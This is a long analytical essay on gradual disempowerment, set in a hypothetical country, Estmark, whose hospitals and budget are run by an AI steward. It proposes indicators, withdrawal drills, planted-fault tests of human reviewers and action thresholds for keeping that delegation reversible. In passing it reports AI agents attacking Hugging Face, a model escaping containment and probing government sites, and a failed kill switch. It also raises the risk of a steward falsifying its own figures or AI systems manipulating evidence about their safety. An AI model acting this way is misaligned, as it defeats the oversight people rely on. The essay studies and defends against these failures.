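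Its title refers to the possibility that fear of advanced AI will cause an upheaval before the technology arrives. A warning of disempowerment might then prove wrong because it persuaded people to prevent that outcome.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of the money on changing laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Competition between countries would also put any country that held back at a disadvantage. The historical examples are less reassuring than they seem. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Striking writers could stop productions because studios still needed them, and AI could remove that kind of bargaining power.

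Resistance therefore depends on timing. People can probably still force a change while the economy needs their work, but they may see little need for one while incomes are rising. Egypt shows that rising average incomes don't guarantee calm. However, the paper also acknowledges that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades.

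To test which view fits Estmark, an assessor could list every campaign that opposed a decision by the steward and had majority support in independent polls, then record how many changed the decision. If the critique is right, campaigns should become more frequent as people lose influence, and many should succeed. Fewer campaigns would be hard to interpret, since people may be satisfied or may have given up. A falling success rate would be a clearer warning that people are losing influence.

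### Trends that would show lock-in approaching

Greater use of AI counts as a move toward lock-in only if it weakens one of the ways people could still change course, and if that loss would be slow or hard to reverse. Suppose Estmark had kept these records.

| Way of changing course | Indicator | At the handover | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electing new leaders | Share of the budget that a new government could redirect within its four-year term | 40% | 8% |
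| Refusing to work | Share of police, power and payment services that would stop in a strike | 70% | 10% |
| Protesting | Share of campaigns with majority support that changed a decision | 60% | 15% |
| Proposing an alternative | Organisations able to draft a full budget without the steward | 6 | 0 |
| Holding different views | Spread of opinion on how to weigh health against schooling (handover = 100) | 100 | 60 |

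All five indicators are moving in the same direction, which matters more than a change in any one of them. When every route for public influence narrows at once, voters who lose one can't use another to get it back. A single change is less worrying, since strikes could lose their force while elections still worked well, and opinions may converge because people have learned the right answer. The fall from six organisations to none is the hardest change to reverse, because those organisations would have to train new staff first.

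The indicators can also suggest that lock-in has not happened. If a new government moved a fifth of the budget in its first two years, against the steward's advice, that would be strong evidence that elections still worked, no matter how many decisions the steward made.

If the decline continued at the same rate, the share of the budget that a new government could allocate would reach zero halfway between years 12 and 13. A recession could bring that date forward if it shrank the budget, because the same contracts would then take up a larger share. Parliament could push the date back by refusing new contracts that outlast its own term.

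## Testing whether the arrangement can still be undone

Estmark's parliament can dismiss the steward by a simple majority vote in an afternoon, but getting the hospitals, the grid and the budget to work without it could take years. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep the legal authority and the physical means to stop an AI system and still find it very hard to do so, because it has nothing to put in the system's place. In their view, what matters is whether people can reverse the delegation in practice.

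Officials can also keep formal authority while losing actual control. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), an analysis of AI in government, describes systems that find, rank and summarise information for officials. Such a system influences decisions by leaving information out of the record and choosing which option to offer as the default, even though officials still sign everything. If Estmark's ministers wanted to suspend the steward, it would probably write their briefing on the consequences.

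Stopping a system also does not undo what it has already done. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines incidents in which AI agents failed their users. Users could easily hand over authority, but they had few ways to limit an agent in advance, stop it while it was acting or reverse its actions afterwards. Some regained control only through an administrator, a second device or the police. People can undo an action only if the operation was designed to preserve what they need to reverse it. Engineers might restart Estmark's reserve power plants within months if the steward had mothballed them, but Estmark would have to build new ones if the steward had sold them for scrap.

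### Measuring reversibility

An assessor needs to know how long it would take to restore a service under human control or with another system, how much people would lose in the meantime, and whether both figures are growing from year to year.

If a region's hospitals fall to a share w of normal capacity when the steward stops, then recover steadily over T weeks, they lose the equivalent of (1 − w)T/2 weeks of normal treatment. Yearly tests in Estmark might give these results.

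| Test | Capacity on the first day | Weeks to recover | Weeks of normal treatment lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 40% | 10 | 3.0 |
| Year 11 | 30% | 13 | 4.6 |
| Year 12 | 20% | 17 | 6.8 |

Over two years, the recovery time grows by 70 percent and the lost treatment more than doubles. Deaths could keep falling and incomes rising during that time, because the steward runs normally outside the tests. Recovery time is also part of the response time R in the earlier timing calculation, so warnings have to come sooner as it grows. The assessor should report extra deaths, missed pensions and money separately, since a single total would depend on how they were weighted.

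Shu and Wei (2026) explain in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* why these figures tend to grow. Once an organisation routes work through an AI system, it redesigns its screens around the system's output, cuts staff and lets its procedures for exceptions fall out of use. Other software starts to rely on the system's data. Reversing the decision becomes more expensive, even if everyone regarded it as provisional.

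*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) predicts that taking work back becomes suddenly harder once people have delegated more than a certain amount. The prediction is untested, but if it is right, a very bad result could come right after several years of mild ones.

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, warns that organisations under pressure to be productive keep delegating more. It recommends a register of all delegated work, and says people should be able to take work back routinely and without embarrassment. Estmark's assessors could use such a register to decide what to test.

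### Withdrawal drills

The most direct test is to have staff work without the steward in one place for a limited time. Estmark could pick one of its ten hospital regions at random and start with a single shift, then try a weekend, then two weeks. The steward would keep running in the background, hidden from staff, so that testers could bring it back at once if patients were in danger. A region that kept using the steward as usual would serve as a comparison. Park and colleagues recommend such "fire drills" because they also give people practice.

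Treatment delays, wrong doses and postponed operations are better measures of harm from a drill than deaths, because they are common enough to count and show trouble sooner. A region of one million people has about 330 deaths in two weeks, and chance shifts that number by about 18. A drill would have to cause about 36 extra deaths before the increase was noticeable, and the testers should have stopped it long before then.

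A drill in one region can make a national withdrawal look much easier than it would be. In the earlier example, Estmark had enough doctors who could work unaided to cover only two regions at a time. If the region being tested can borrow them, it will do well, but a national withdrawal would leave eight regions without cover. The testers should forbid hospitals from borrowing staff or sending patients elsewhere. They should also keep the date secret from both the steward and the staff, because either could prepare by clearing the waiting list or stocking up on supplies.

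Short drills can also make an arrangement look easier to undo than it is. Exhausted staff can keep a hospital going for two weeks but not for a year, and a drill does not show what happens when equipment needs replacing. A short drill can also make a temporary loss look permanent. If a hospital is still at 60 percent of capacity when the drill ends, the result shows only that it could not fully recover within two weeks. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against inferring that a loss is permanent because recovery has not happened by some arbitrary date. To call a loss irreversible, an assessor would have to explain why no realistic way to recover remains.

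Some functions are too dangerous to test live. Engineers have to practise restoring a region's power on a simulator, for example, because nobody should black out a region to see how long they need. The budget is much safer to test, because parliament could ask the finance ministry to draft a complete one by hand while the steward's budget stays in force. Nobody at the ministry could do this today, so the test would first show how long it takes to recruit and train people who can.

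### Switching to another provider

Replacing the steward with another company's system might be quicker than returning the work to people. Estmark could give a second system the same data for several months without letting it act, and then put it in charge of one region. The testers should measure the time from when parliament orders the change, because transferring the data and renegotiating contracts may take longer than preparing the new system.

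While the second system only watches, nobody sees the consequences of its decisions. If it would have closed a ward, the ward stays open. The current provider also has reason to cooperate in a planned test, but might not in a dispute or bankruptcy.

A successful switch would give parliament some bargaining power over the provider. It could also show what is blocking new budget weights. If the second system also rejects them as unaffordable, the cause is probably the contracts Estmark has already signed. But parliament could change stewards every year and still be unable to govern without one, so this test cannot replace the withdrawal drills.

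### Planting errors for human reviewers

Officials may be able to overrule the steward's individual decisions without withdrawing it entirely. Shu and Wei propose that AI should never have authority over decisions that are very hard to reverse, control critical resources directly, or expand its own powers without outside approval. They present a theorem that people remain in control under these limits. But the theorem assumes that the people approving decisions exercise real judgment, and Shu and Wei warn that hurried reviewers with little information may simply approve the AI's proposals.

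They suggest measuring how often people override AI decisions. An example with 1,000 of the steward's proposals shows why this figure is hard to interpret on its own.

| | Bad proposals | Stopped by reviewers | Override rate | Share of bad proposals caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 50 | 40 | 4% | 80% |
| Year 10, if the steward has improved | 10 | 8 | 0.8% | 80% |
| Year 10, if reviewers have stopped looking | 50 | 8 | 0.8% | 16% |

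The override rate in year 10 is the same whether the steward has become better or the reviewers have become worse. To tell the difference, testers need to know how many bad proposals the reviewers accepted. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending reviewers examples they should flag and seeing whether they do.

In Estmark, an independent office could hide 50 faulty proposals among 10,000 real ones over a year. One might close a hospital based on an old population count, and another might commit the next parliament to a 30-year contract. The office would keep a sealed list of the faulty proposals so that none of them took effect. Planted faults should be rare, because reviewers who expect a fault in one of every ten proposals will look harder than they normally do. With only 50, if reviewers catch 60 percent, the true rate could easily be 14 percentage points higher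 or lower.

Reviewers who miss planted faults may be unable to recognise them, or they may have stopped checking. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) recommends randomly varying people's incentives to check while keeping the task the same, and separately testing their ability when they are motivated. Suppose reviewers who earn a bonus for each fault they find catch 75 percent, and the others catch 35 percent. Then most of the problem is lack of effort, and a smaller workload might fix it. If both groups catch 35 percent, the reviewers probably need training.

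Testers can plant only the kinds of fault they think of. A comment on "A few quick thoughts" adds that institutions can fail even when a reviewer spots the problem, because they fear liability or respond too slowly. The office should track whether each flag leads to action in time. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the faults but the ministry blocks only half of those in time, the safeguard stops 40 percent of the faults.

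### When objections change nothing

Patients in Estmark can also appeal when the steward refuses them an operation, and they get a polite explanation within ten days. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) cites the psychologist Tom Tyler's account of why people accept decisions. They want to have a say, to be treated neutrally and with respect, and to get an explanation they can understand. An appeals office could provide all of this without ever changing a decision, and people might accept the steward more readily as a result. The paper says that appeals add legitimacy only if the second look is "more than theatrical".

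*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* is more pessimistic. People need expertise to object, and delegation erodes that expertise, so the channels for objecting would be weakest when people needed them most. In the paper's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Formal channels and rules that reserve attention for important problems delay this to between 25 and 35 years but do not prevent it. These figures describe an imagined society, so they are not a forecast. But even in the simulation, the delay is long enough to train a new generation of doctors and budget officials.

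Some channels may fail because people lack the means to use them. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) reports that many affected people don't have the legal, technical and organisational resources to challenge an AI decision. It recommends complaint templates, shared records of harm and joint legal action. *The Chancellor Trap* recommends that institutions routinely record disagreement, so that dissent does not depend on unusually brave officials. Neither remedy would help much if the people deciding appeals could not work out what the steward had done.

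Estmark can test its appeals office much as it tests its reviewers. Independent testers could submit 100 appeals against decisions they know to be wrong and 100 against decisions they know to be right. If the office upholds 85 of the first group and 10 of the second, it is examining the cases. If it upholds 30 and 28, it is close to deciding at random, although an overall success rate of 29 percent for appeals might look respectable in an annual report.

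Even a good appeals office may only correct individual mistakes. It could overturn thousands of refusals to operate without anyone being able to question how the steward weighs an extra year of life against a year of schooling, so the assessor should also count the appeals that changed a rule.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

No country has withdrawn from an AI steward, but two AI companies halted some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI was the first, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an immediate halt to research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. The company soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then decided job by job what could resume.

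OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for desired results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

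The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a halt to the training of its latest models on 25 September and said it expected to pause again. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, so the pause lasted between six and eleven days, depending on when it began. During the pause, OpenAI kept some AI agents running to attack its new defences and find flaws.

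Anthropic's delay was planned. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Customers kept access to the current models, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects also continued and will make up some of the lost time.

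These cases show that a developer can interrupt its own training within days and restart it selectively. They provide little evidence about withdrawing a system that people depend on. The companies mainly held back future models while customers kept using existing ones, and OpenAI released two new models on 17 November, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports. The equivalent in Estmark would be to postpone the steward's next update while the steward kept running the hospitals.

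Competition limited the pauses too. Amodei called a complete stop to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him describing even six weeks as very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A country that feared falling behind its neighbours would have a similar reason to keep its steward running.

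The technical means of stopping the AI also need testing. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch failed in the September incident. OpenAI has since introduced a control that it says cuts off a research job's access to AI output within 35 seconds of a stop order. However, CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has published no independent results.

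Noticing the problem can take far longer than 35 seconds, as it did after the July attack. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if its monitoring flags a likely serious breach and they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust. In October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for weaknesses they had found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). After Anthropic paused some of its training in August, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

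### What it is worth to keep the choice open

Keeping a steward reversible requires drills, which delay some treatment, and Estmark would also have to pay doctors to practise work the steward does better. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what people expect to learn while they can still reverse the arrangement.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time they see the harms, change has become slow and expensive. One of his cases was lead in petrol, which became hard to remove once car makers had designed engines to run on it. Since he doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem, he advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could detect and correct cheaply.

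Economists had already worked out the value of such flexibility. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the decision to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. They showed that if people expect to learn more about the benefits later, waiting has extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. In a similar result the same year, Claude Henry showed that people who plan for the average outcome as if it were certain will choose the irreversible option too often.

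Suppose Estmark's parliament could make its original decision again, with a 90 percent chance that the steward is good. A full handover brings a benefit of 10 in the first decade. In the second decade, it brings another 10 if the steward is good or a loss of 100 if the steward is bad. The expected total is 10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or 9.

Under a partial handover, enough trained people remain to take over again, but the benefit in the first decade is only 6. Parliament can then either keep the steward, with the same consequences as before, or withdraw safely for a further benefit of 0. If Parliament learns nothing in the first decade, keeping the steward is worth −1 on average, so it withdraws and ends with a total of 6. If it learns for certain whether the steward is good, it keeps the steward only if the steward is good, and the expected total is 6 + 0.9 × 10, or 15.

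A real indicator would be somewhere in between. Suppose it catches 80 percent of bad stewards and raises a false alarm about 10 percent of good ones, and Parliament withdraws whenever the alarm sounds. There is an 81 percent chance that the steward is good and Parliament keeps it, and a 2 percent chance that the steward is bad and Parliament keeps it, so the expected total is 6 + 8.1 − 2, or 12.1.

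| Choice | Total if the steward is good | Total if the steward is bad | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full handover | 20 | −90 | 9 |
| Partial, learning nothing | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Partial, imperfect indicator | 15 on average | −14 on average | 12.1 |
| Partial, perfect information | 16 | 6 | 15 |

Keeping the arrangement reversible without learning anything is therefore worse than a full handover. If the indicator wrongly flags 10 percent of good stewards, it has to catch at least 49 percent of bad ones to justify waiting. That minimum rises with the false alarm rate, reaching 67 percent when the indicator wrongly flags 30 percent of good stewards.

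With the same indicator, a full handover is the better choice if the chance of a bad steward is below about 6 percent. The partial handover also loses its advantage if the loss from withdrawal is more than about 18 instead of zero. Drills can show whether that loss is growing, and tests of the reviewers can show how many faults they would catch. Neither helps much if bad stewards behave well only while people can still replace them, because the indicator might then catch hardly any of them.

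Waiting also causes irreversible losses. The four points that Estmark gives up in the first decade include deaths that a full handover would have prevented. But the partial handover may have benefits that the sum leaves out. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* suggests that people who do and review the work can become better supervisors, improve the AI with their corrections, and learn which tasks they can safely delegate later.

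OpenAI's use of one of its models is a small example of such learning. IT Brief New Zealand quotes the company as saying that limited access let it observe the model in practice and pause when problems emerged. Using the model revealed behaviour that earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI improved its safeguards before restoring limited access.

Early outcome data makes the partial handover look like a mistake. After ten years it has brought a benefit of 6, compared with 10 for a full handover, and a minister who compared deaths and incomes in two such countries would say that caution had forfeited 40 percent of the benefit. In most cases the second decade would not change the minister's mind. Of 100 countries that chose a full handover, 90 would end with 20, more than any cautious country could achieve, and the other ten would end with −90.

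## Deciding in advance which warnings trigger action

When an indicator raises an alarm about Estmark's steward, parliament needs to know how likely the alarm is to be false and what to do next. Both questions are easier to settle before an alarm occurs.

### How much one alarm proves

Suppose 1,000 countries have stewards, and 100 of the stewards are bad. A yearly test, like the imperfect indicator in the handover example, catches 80 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the good ones. It raises 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so only 47 percent of the flagged stewards are bad (80 of 170). Of the 830 stewards that pass, 20 (2.4 percent) are bad.

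These figures depend heavily on how common bad stewards are. If only one steward in a hundred were bad, about 7 percent of flagged stewards would be bad. Nobody knows the true proportion, so an assessor should give parliament the results for several possible proportions.

False alarms also add up over the years. A good steward has a 90 percent chance of passing each test, but only a 35 percent chance of passing ten in a row if the results are independent. If a parliament dismissed its steward at the first alarm, a good steward would have a 65 percent chance of being dismissed within those ten tests.

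A second indicator can help. The table assumes that it is as accurate as the first and that its mistakes are unrelated.

| Rule for acting | Bad stewards caught | Good stewards flagged | Chance that a flagged steward is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator raises an alarm | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Both indicators raise an alarm | 64% | 1% | 88% |
| Either indicator raises an alarm | 96% | 19% | 36% |

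An alarm is much more convincing when both indicators raise it, but waiting for both misses 36 percent of bad stewards. Estmark could therefore use both rules. An alarm from either indicator would trigger a minor measure, such as extra drills, and parliament would take part of the work away from the steward only if both indicators raised an alarm.

Parliament could also act only when the same indicator raises an alarm two years in a row. That would lower a good steward's chance of a false alarm over ten years from 65 to 8 percent. But confirming an alarm takes at least another year, and Estmark's hospitals have only two years before their correction window closes. Repeating a test also guards only against chance errors. If the testers use a faulty answer key, the result will be wrong every year.

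### Indicators that share their mistakes

Suppose the same software marks both of Estmark's tests, and the tests now share half their false alarms. Then 45 good stewards are flagged by both tests instead of nine, and 72 bad stewards instead of 64. A steward flagged by both is then bad 62 percent of the time (72 of 117), not 88 percent. If the two tests always agreed, the figure would fall back to 47 percent.

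When AI models do the marking, they are likely to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The overlap was substantially higher for accurate models and for models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. This is a problem because people find it harder to spot a capable model's mistakes and so rely more on other models to check it.

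Buying a different kind of system may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with specialised judging models from two vendors and found that the two kinds made correlated errors. Some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters, and two specialised models are too few to represent all such systems.

AI developers often keep a training example only if enough AI judges agree on it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proposes giving agreement less weight when the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Estmark could do this with its indicators, but it would be better to choose indicators that are unlikely to go wrong for the same reason, such as a timed drill in a hospital and a lawyer's count of long-term contracts.

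### Who collects the figures

The steward runs Estmark's hospitals and budget, so it produces most of the figures that parliament would use to judge it. It could make them look better just by recording postponed operations as rescheduled ones. Any figure that could trigger action must therefore have another source if the steward produces it or can influence it.

AI companies face a similar problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, warns that AI systems used inside AI companies might manipulate the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic wants outside reviewers who know how tests can mislead, have no financial interest in Anthropic and don't depend entirely on AI companies for their income. They may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

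These are sensible conditions, but Anthropic chooses the reviewers itself and describes the practice as an experiment. Anthropic has to complete a full outside review only if a risk report both covers AI that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and leaves important information out of its public version.

To collect its own figures, Estmark would need an office with

- sources that the steward can't alter, such as household interviews, funeral records and separate electricity meters
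- staff and computers that can work without the steward or another model from its developer
- funding that parliament fixes by law for several years, because the steward drafts the rest of the budget
- the right to enter any hospital or power station, and to choose whom to test and when without telling the steward
- the right to publish its results without anyone's approval
- enough time to check samples of the steward's own figures.

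Such checks can take little work. The office could pick 2,000 funerals at random and look for each death in the steward's register. If all 2,000 are there, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.15 percent on the share of missing deaths, or around 130 a year. Hidden deaths could then account for little of the 15,000 fewer deaths the steward reports, provided the funeral records are complete.

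### A famine that forecasters saw coming

An action threshold is an indicator value, fixed in advance, that triggers a stated response. Without one, ministers can explain away almost any result, for example by saying that this year's scans were unusually hard or that one more round of tests would settle the matter. Fixing the threshold early means people argue about it before anyone knows whom the result will embarrass. It also gives hospitals time to prepare the response.

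A threshold in the wrong place can delay action, as it did in Somalia. The United Nations began declaring famine in the south of the country in July 2011. By then, a UN food security unit and FEWS NET, a warning network funded by the US government, had been issuing warnings for 11 months, according to the network's *When early warning is not enough* (2012). In March they had warned specifically of famine. Chatham House's *Managing Famine Risk* shows the warnings becoming more urgent, from possible poor rains to a worst case that was already happening.

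According to ENN's *The 2011 famine in Somalia*, aid did not increase until the famine declaration, which by definition came too late. Mongabay's *Delayed response to Somalia famine cost thousands of lives* (2012) reports a British government estimate that 50,000 to 100,000 people died in the East African food crisis, perhaps half of them children under five.

In effect, the declaration of famine was the threshold for action. But a famine begins only when many people are already dying of hunger, so the threshold relied on a lagging indicator. Forecasters also had leading indicators, such as rainfall and food prices, but nobody was required to act when those got worse.

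Better forecasts would probably not have changed this. Rob Bailey, who led research on the delay at Chatham House, told PreventionWeb that two decades of work on information and coordination had brought at best marginal improvements, and none in Somalia. FEWS NET pointed to the lack of incentives for acting early. Aid agencies also need access, money and enough staff to act on a warning, and ENN notes that some of the most important agencies were missing from Somalia. Estmark should therefore check that its planned responses are still possible, as well as checking its indicators, since a threshold that triggers retraining is useless if the last teachers have retired.

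*Famine Early Warning and Early Action* calls delay a defining characteristic of food emergencies in the Horn of Africa and the Sahel over three decades, so Somalia was not an isolated failure. But as with asbestos, a record of disasters can't show how often warnings are wrong.

### Thresholds in AI companies' safety rules

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised stricter safeguards if a model reached certain levels of ability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety measures could not keep up. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

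Anthropic (2026) said that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't establish that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took longer, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available.

The company also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited "heightened competition" in a statement reported by Firstpost. In its current policy, from July 2026, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, but adds that this had not yet happened.

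The company now commits to delaying AI development only while it has a clear lead, meaning it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Otherwise, it says it would strongly consider a pause. The delay it announced in November 2026 shows that a company can still choose caution, but outsiders can't plan on that as they could with a binding rule.

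In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi writes that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concedes that the company had let people believe it was binding itself to pause. Someone replied that Anthropic employees had told them so more than a dozen times.

The earlier thresholds had some effect. Anthropic says it developed better filters against dangerous requests to meet its stricter standard, which it activated in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy. The thresholds seem to have worked best where the company could respond without a major sacrifice. The commitment that could have required the largest sacrifice did not last.

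OpenAI also began to change its rules as one of its models approached a threshold. In August 2026 it reported preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the "Critical" level for hacking ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company rewriting its framework. Changing a rule just as it starts to matter is a reason for suspicion, but a rewrite can also make a rule stricter, and OpenAI was adding monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 percent.

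OpenAI has since proposed limits that all developers would share. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models passed an agreed level of ability. Shared limits could solve Anthropic's problem with competitors, since a careful company would no longer fall behind. OpenAI wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist admits that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

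Estmark's parliament could write its thresholds into law and make them harder to loosen than to tighten. It should also decide how to handle unclear results. If the response would impose little burden, parliament could treat an unclear result as if it had crossed the threshold, much as Anthropic applied stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had reached one.

### What caution costs

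False alarms can lead to deaths. Suppose parliament suspends the steward for six months after every alarm, and deaths return to their old level during that time. Each suspension would then cause 7,500 additional deaths. A good steward with a 10 percent chance of a false alarm each year would be wrongly suspended once a decade on average. These deaths would be as real as deaths from a blackout, even though nobody could identify the victims.

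In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the strongest general case against long delays. He argues that a world waiting for safer AI isn't safe either, because around 170,000 people die every day. He compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to a risky operation on a patient with an otherwise fatal disease.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. Successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it increases life expectancy when

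(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

People who cared only about how long they would live should therefore accept any risk below about 97 percent that superintelligence kills everyone. If it added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would fall to 33 percent. If quality of life stays the same, the general limit is 1 − m₁/m₀, where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch. Estmark's steward has reduced deaths by 15 percent, so the same reasoning would justify at most a 15 percent risk that it kills everyone.

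Bostrom also works out how long to wait if waiting makes AI safer. If the risk starts at p and falls at a rate r, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With his death rates and a 20 percent risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. With a 50 percent risk, it is about nine years. If the risk shrinks by only a hundredth each year, the model recommends launching at once in both cases, because waiting achieves too little.

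In a later version of the model, developers keep working on the system and testing it until the results are good enough to launch. This does better than fixing a launch date in advance. Bostrom adds that the value of testing depends on whether the people in charge will act on the results. His argument therefore supports action thresholds, though it counts against long pauses. He also warns that pausing too early may leave people less willing to pause later, when it would help more.

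Bostrom counts only people alive now and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that many people also care about future generations, and that most would not accept a sizeable risk of everyone dying in exchange for a very long life. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to consent first.

But counting future generations doesn't settle the dispute. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that AI replacing humanity would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive, but that intelligent life from Earth could still spread through the universe.

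Bostrom's model also leaves out lock-in, so a steward that fixed one set of values forever while keeping everyone healthy and content would count as a success.

### How the size and permanence of the harm matter

Suppose a six-month suspension would cause 7,500 deaths in Estmark whether the steward is good or bad, but would give people time to prevent the harm a bad one would cause. On average, the suspension saves lives if the chance that the steward is bad exceeds 7,500 divided by the number of deaths that suspending a bad steward would prevent.

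| Harm if a bad steward continues | Deaths | Suspension saves lives if the chance of a bad steward is above |
|---|---|---|
| A blackout lasting several weeks | 5,000 | Never |
| Failing hospitals that take two years to recover | 30,000 | 25% |
| Failing hospitals that take ten years to recover | 150,000 | 5% |

After one alarm, when the chance is 47 percent, a suspension would be justified for either kind of hospital failure but not for the blackout. If the steward passes the test, the chance is only 2.4 percent and a suspension would do more harm than good in all three cases. The two hospital failures kill the same number of people per year, so the difference comes only from how long recovery takes.

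States face a similar choice about superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest once the harm from losing control exceeds the expected benefit of getting ahead of its rivals. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the value of a short pause depends partly on how much hazard remains and how much of what is learned will stay useful. If Estmark suspended its steward for six months and learned nothing, it would lose most of the value of waiting.

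The calculation doesn't work for lock-in, which may never cause a death. Parliament would have to decide how many lives it would give up so that later voters could choose different budget weights, and some citizens would say none. But early responses to lock-in can do little harm. If parliament refuses to sign contracts that outlast its term, it may pay a little more for power stations, but probably few people will die as a result.

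### Estmark's assessment sheet

The sheet below has one indicator each for trajectory, fragility, reversibility and competence. The thresholds are illustrative, since real ones would have to come from trials and from parliament's judgement about costs. None of the responses suspends the steward, because the hospitals could not yet cope without it.

If each of the four indicators had a 10 percent chance of a false alarm each year, and these were independent, a good steward would cross at least one threshold in 34 percent of years but two or more in only 5 percent. A single crossing should therefore trigger only the response in its own row. If the steward crosses two or more thresholds in the same year, parliament should also stop giving it new tasks and open a public inquiry.

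Estmark crossed three thresholds in year 10. This is weaker evidence than three independent alarms would be, because a shortage of people who can work without the steward may affect several indicators at once. Parliament also chose the thresholds after seeing most of the results, so next year's results will be a fairer test.

| Property | Indicator | How often, and who measures it | Threshold (illustrative) | Result in year 10 | Response |
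|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Share of the budget that a new government could redirect within its term | Yearly, by independent auditors | Below 20% | 8% (crossed) | Sign no contracts that outlast the current parliament |
| Fragility | Increase in people without power when a simulated loss of generation grows from 10% to 15% | Every six months and after major updates, by engineers with their own simulation | More than 3 times as many | 30 times as many (crossed) | Reopen reserve plants and limit how far failures can spread between regions |
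| Reversibility | Weeks of normal treatment lost in a regional withdrawal drill | Yearly, by the independent office | More than 4 | 3.0 (not crossed) | Add trained staff and repeat the drill within six months |
| Competence | Share of tumours that doctors in their fifth year of practice find without the steward | Yearly, by the independent office | Below 60% | 40% (crossed) | Have the last experienced doctors start teaching at once |
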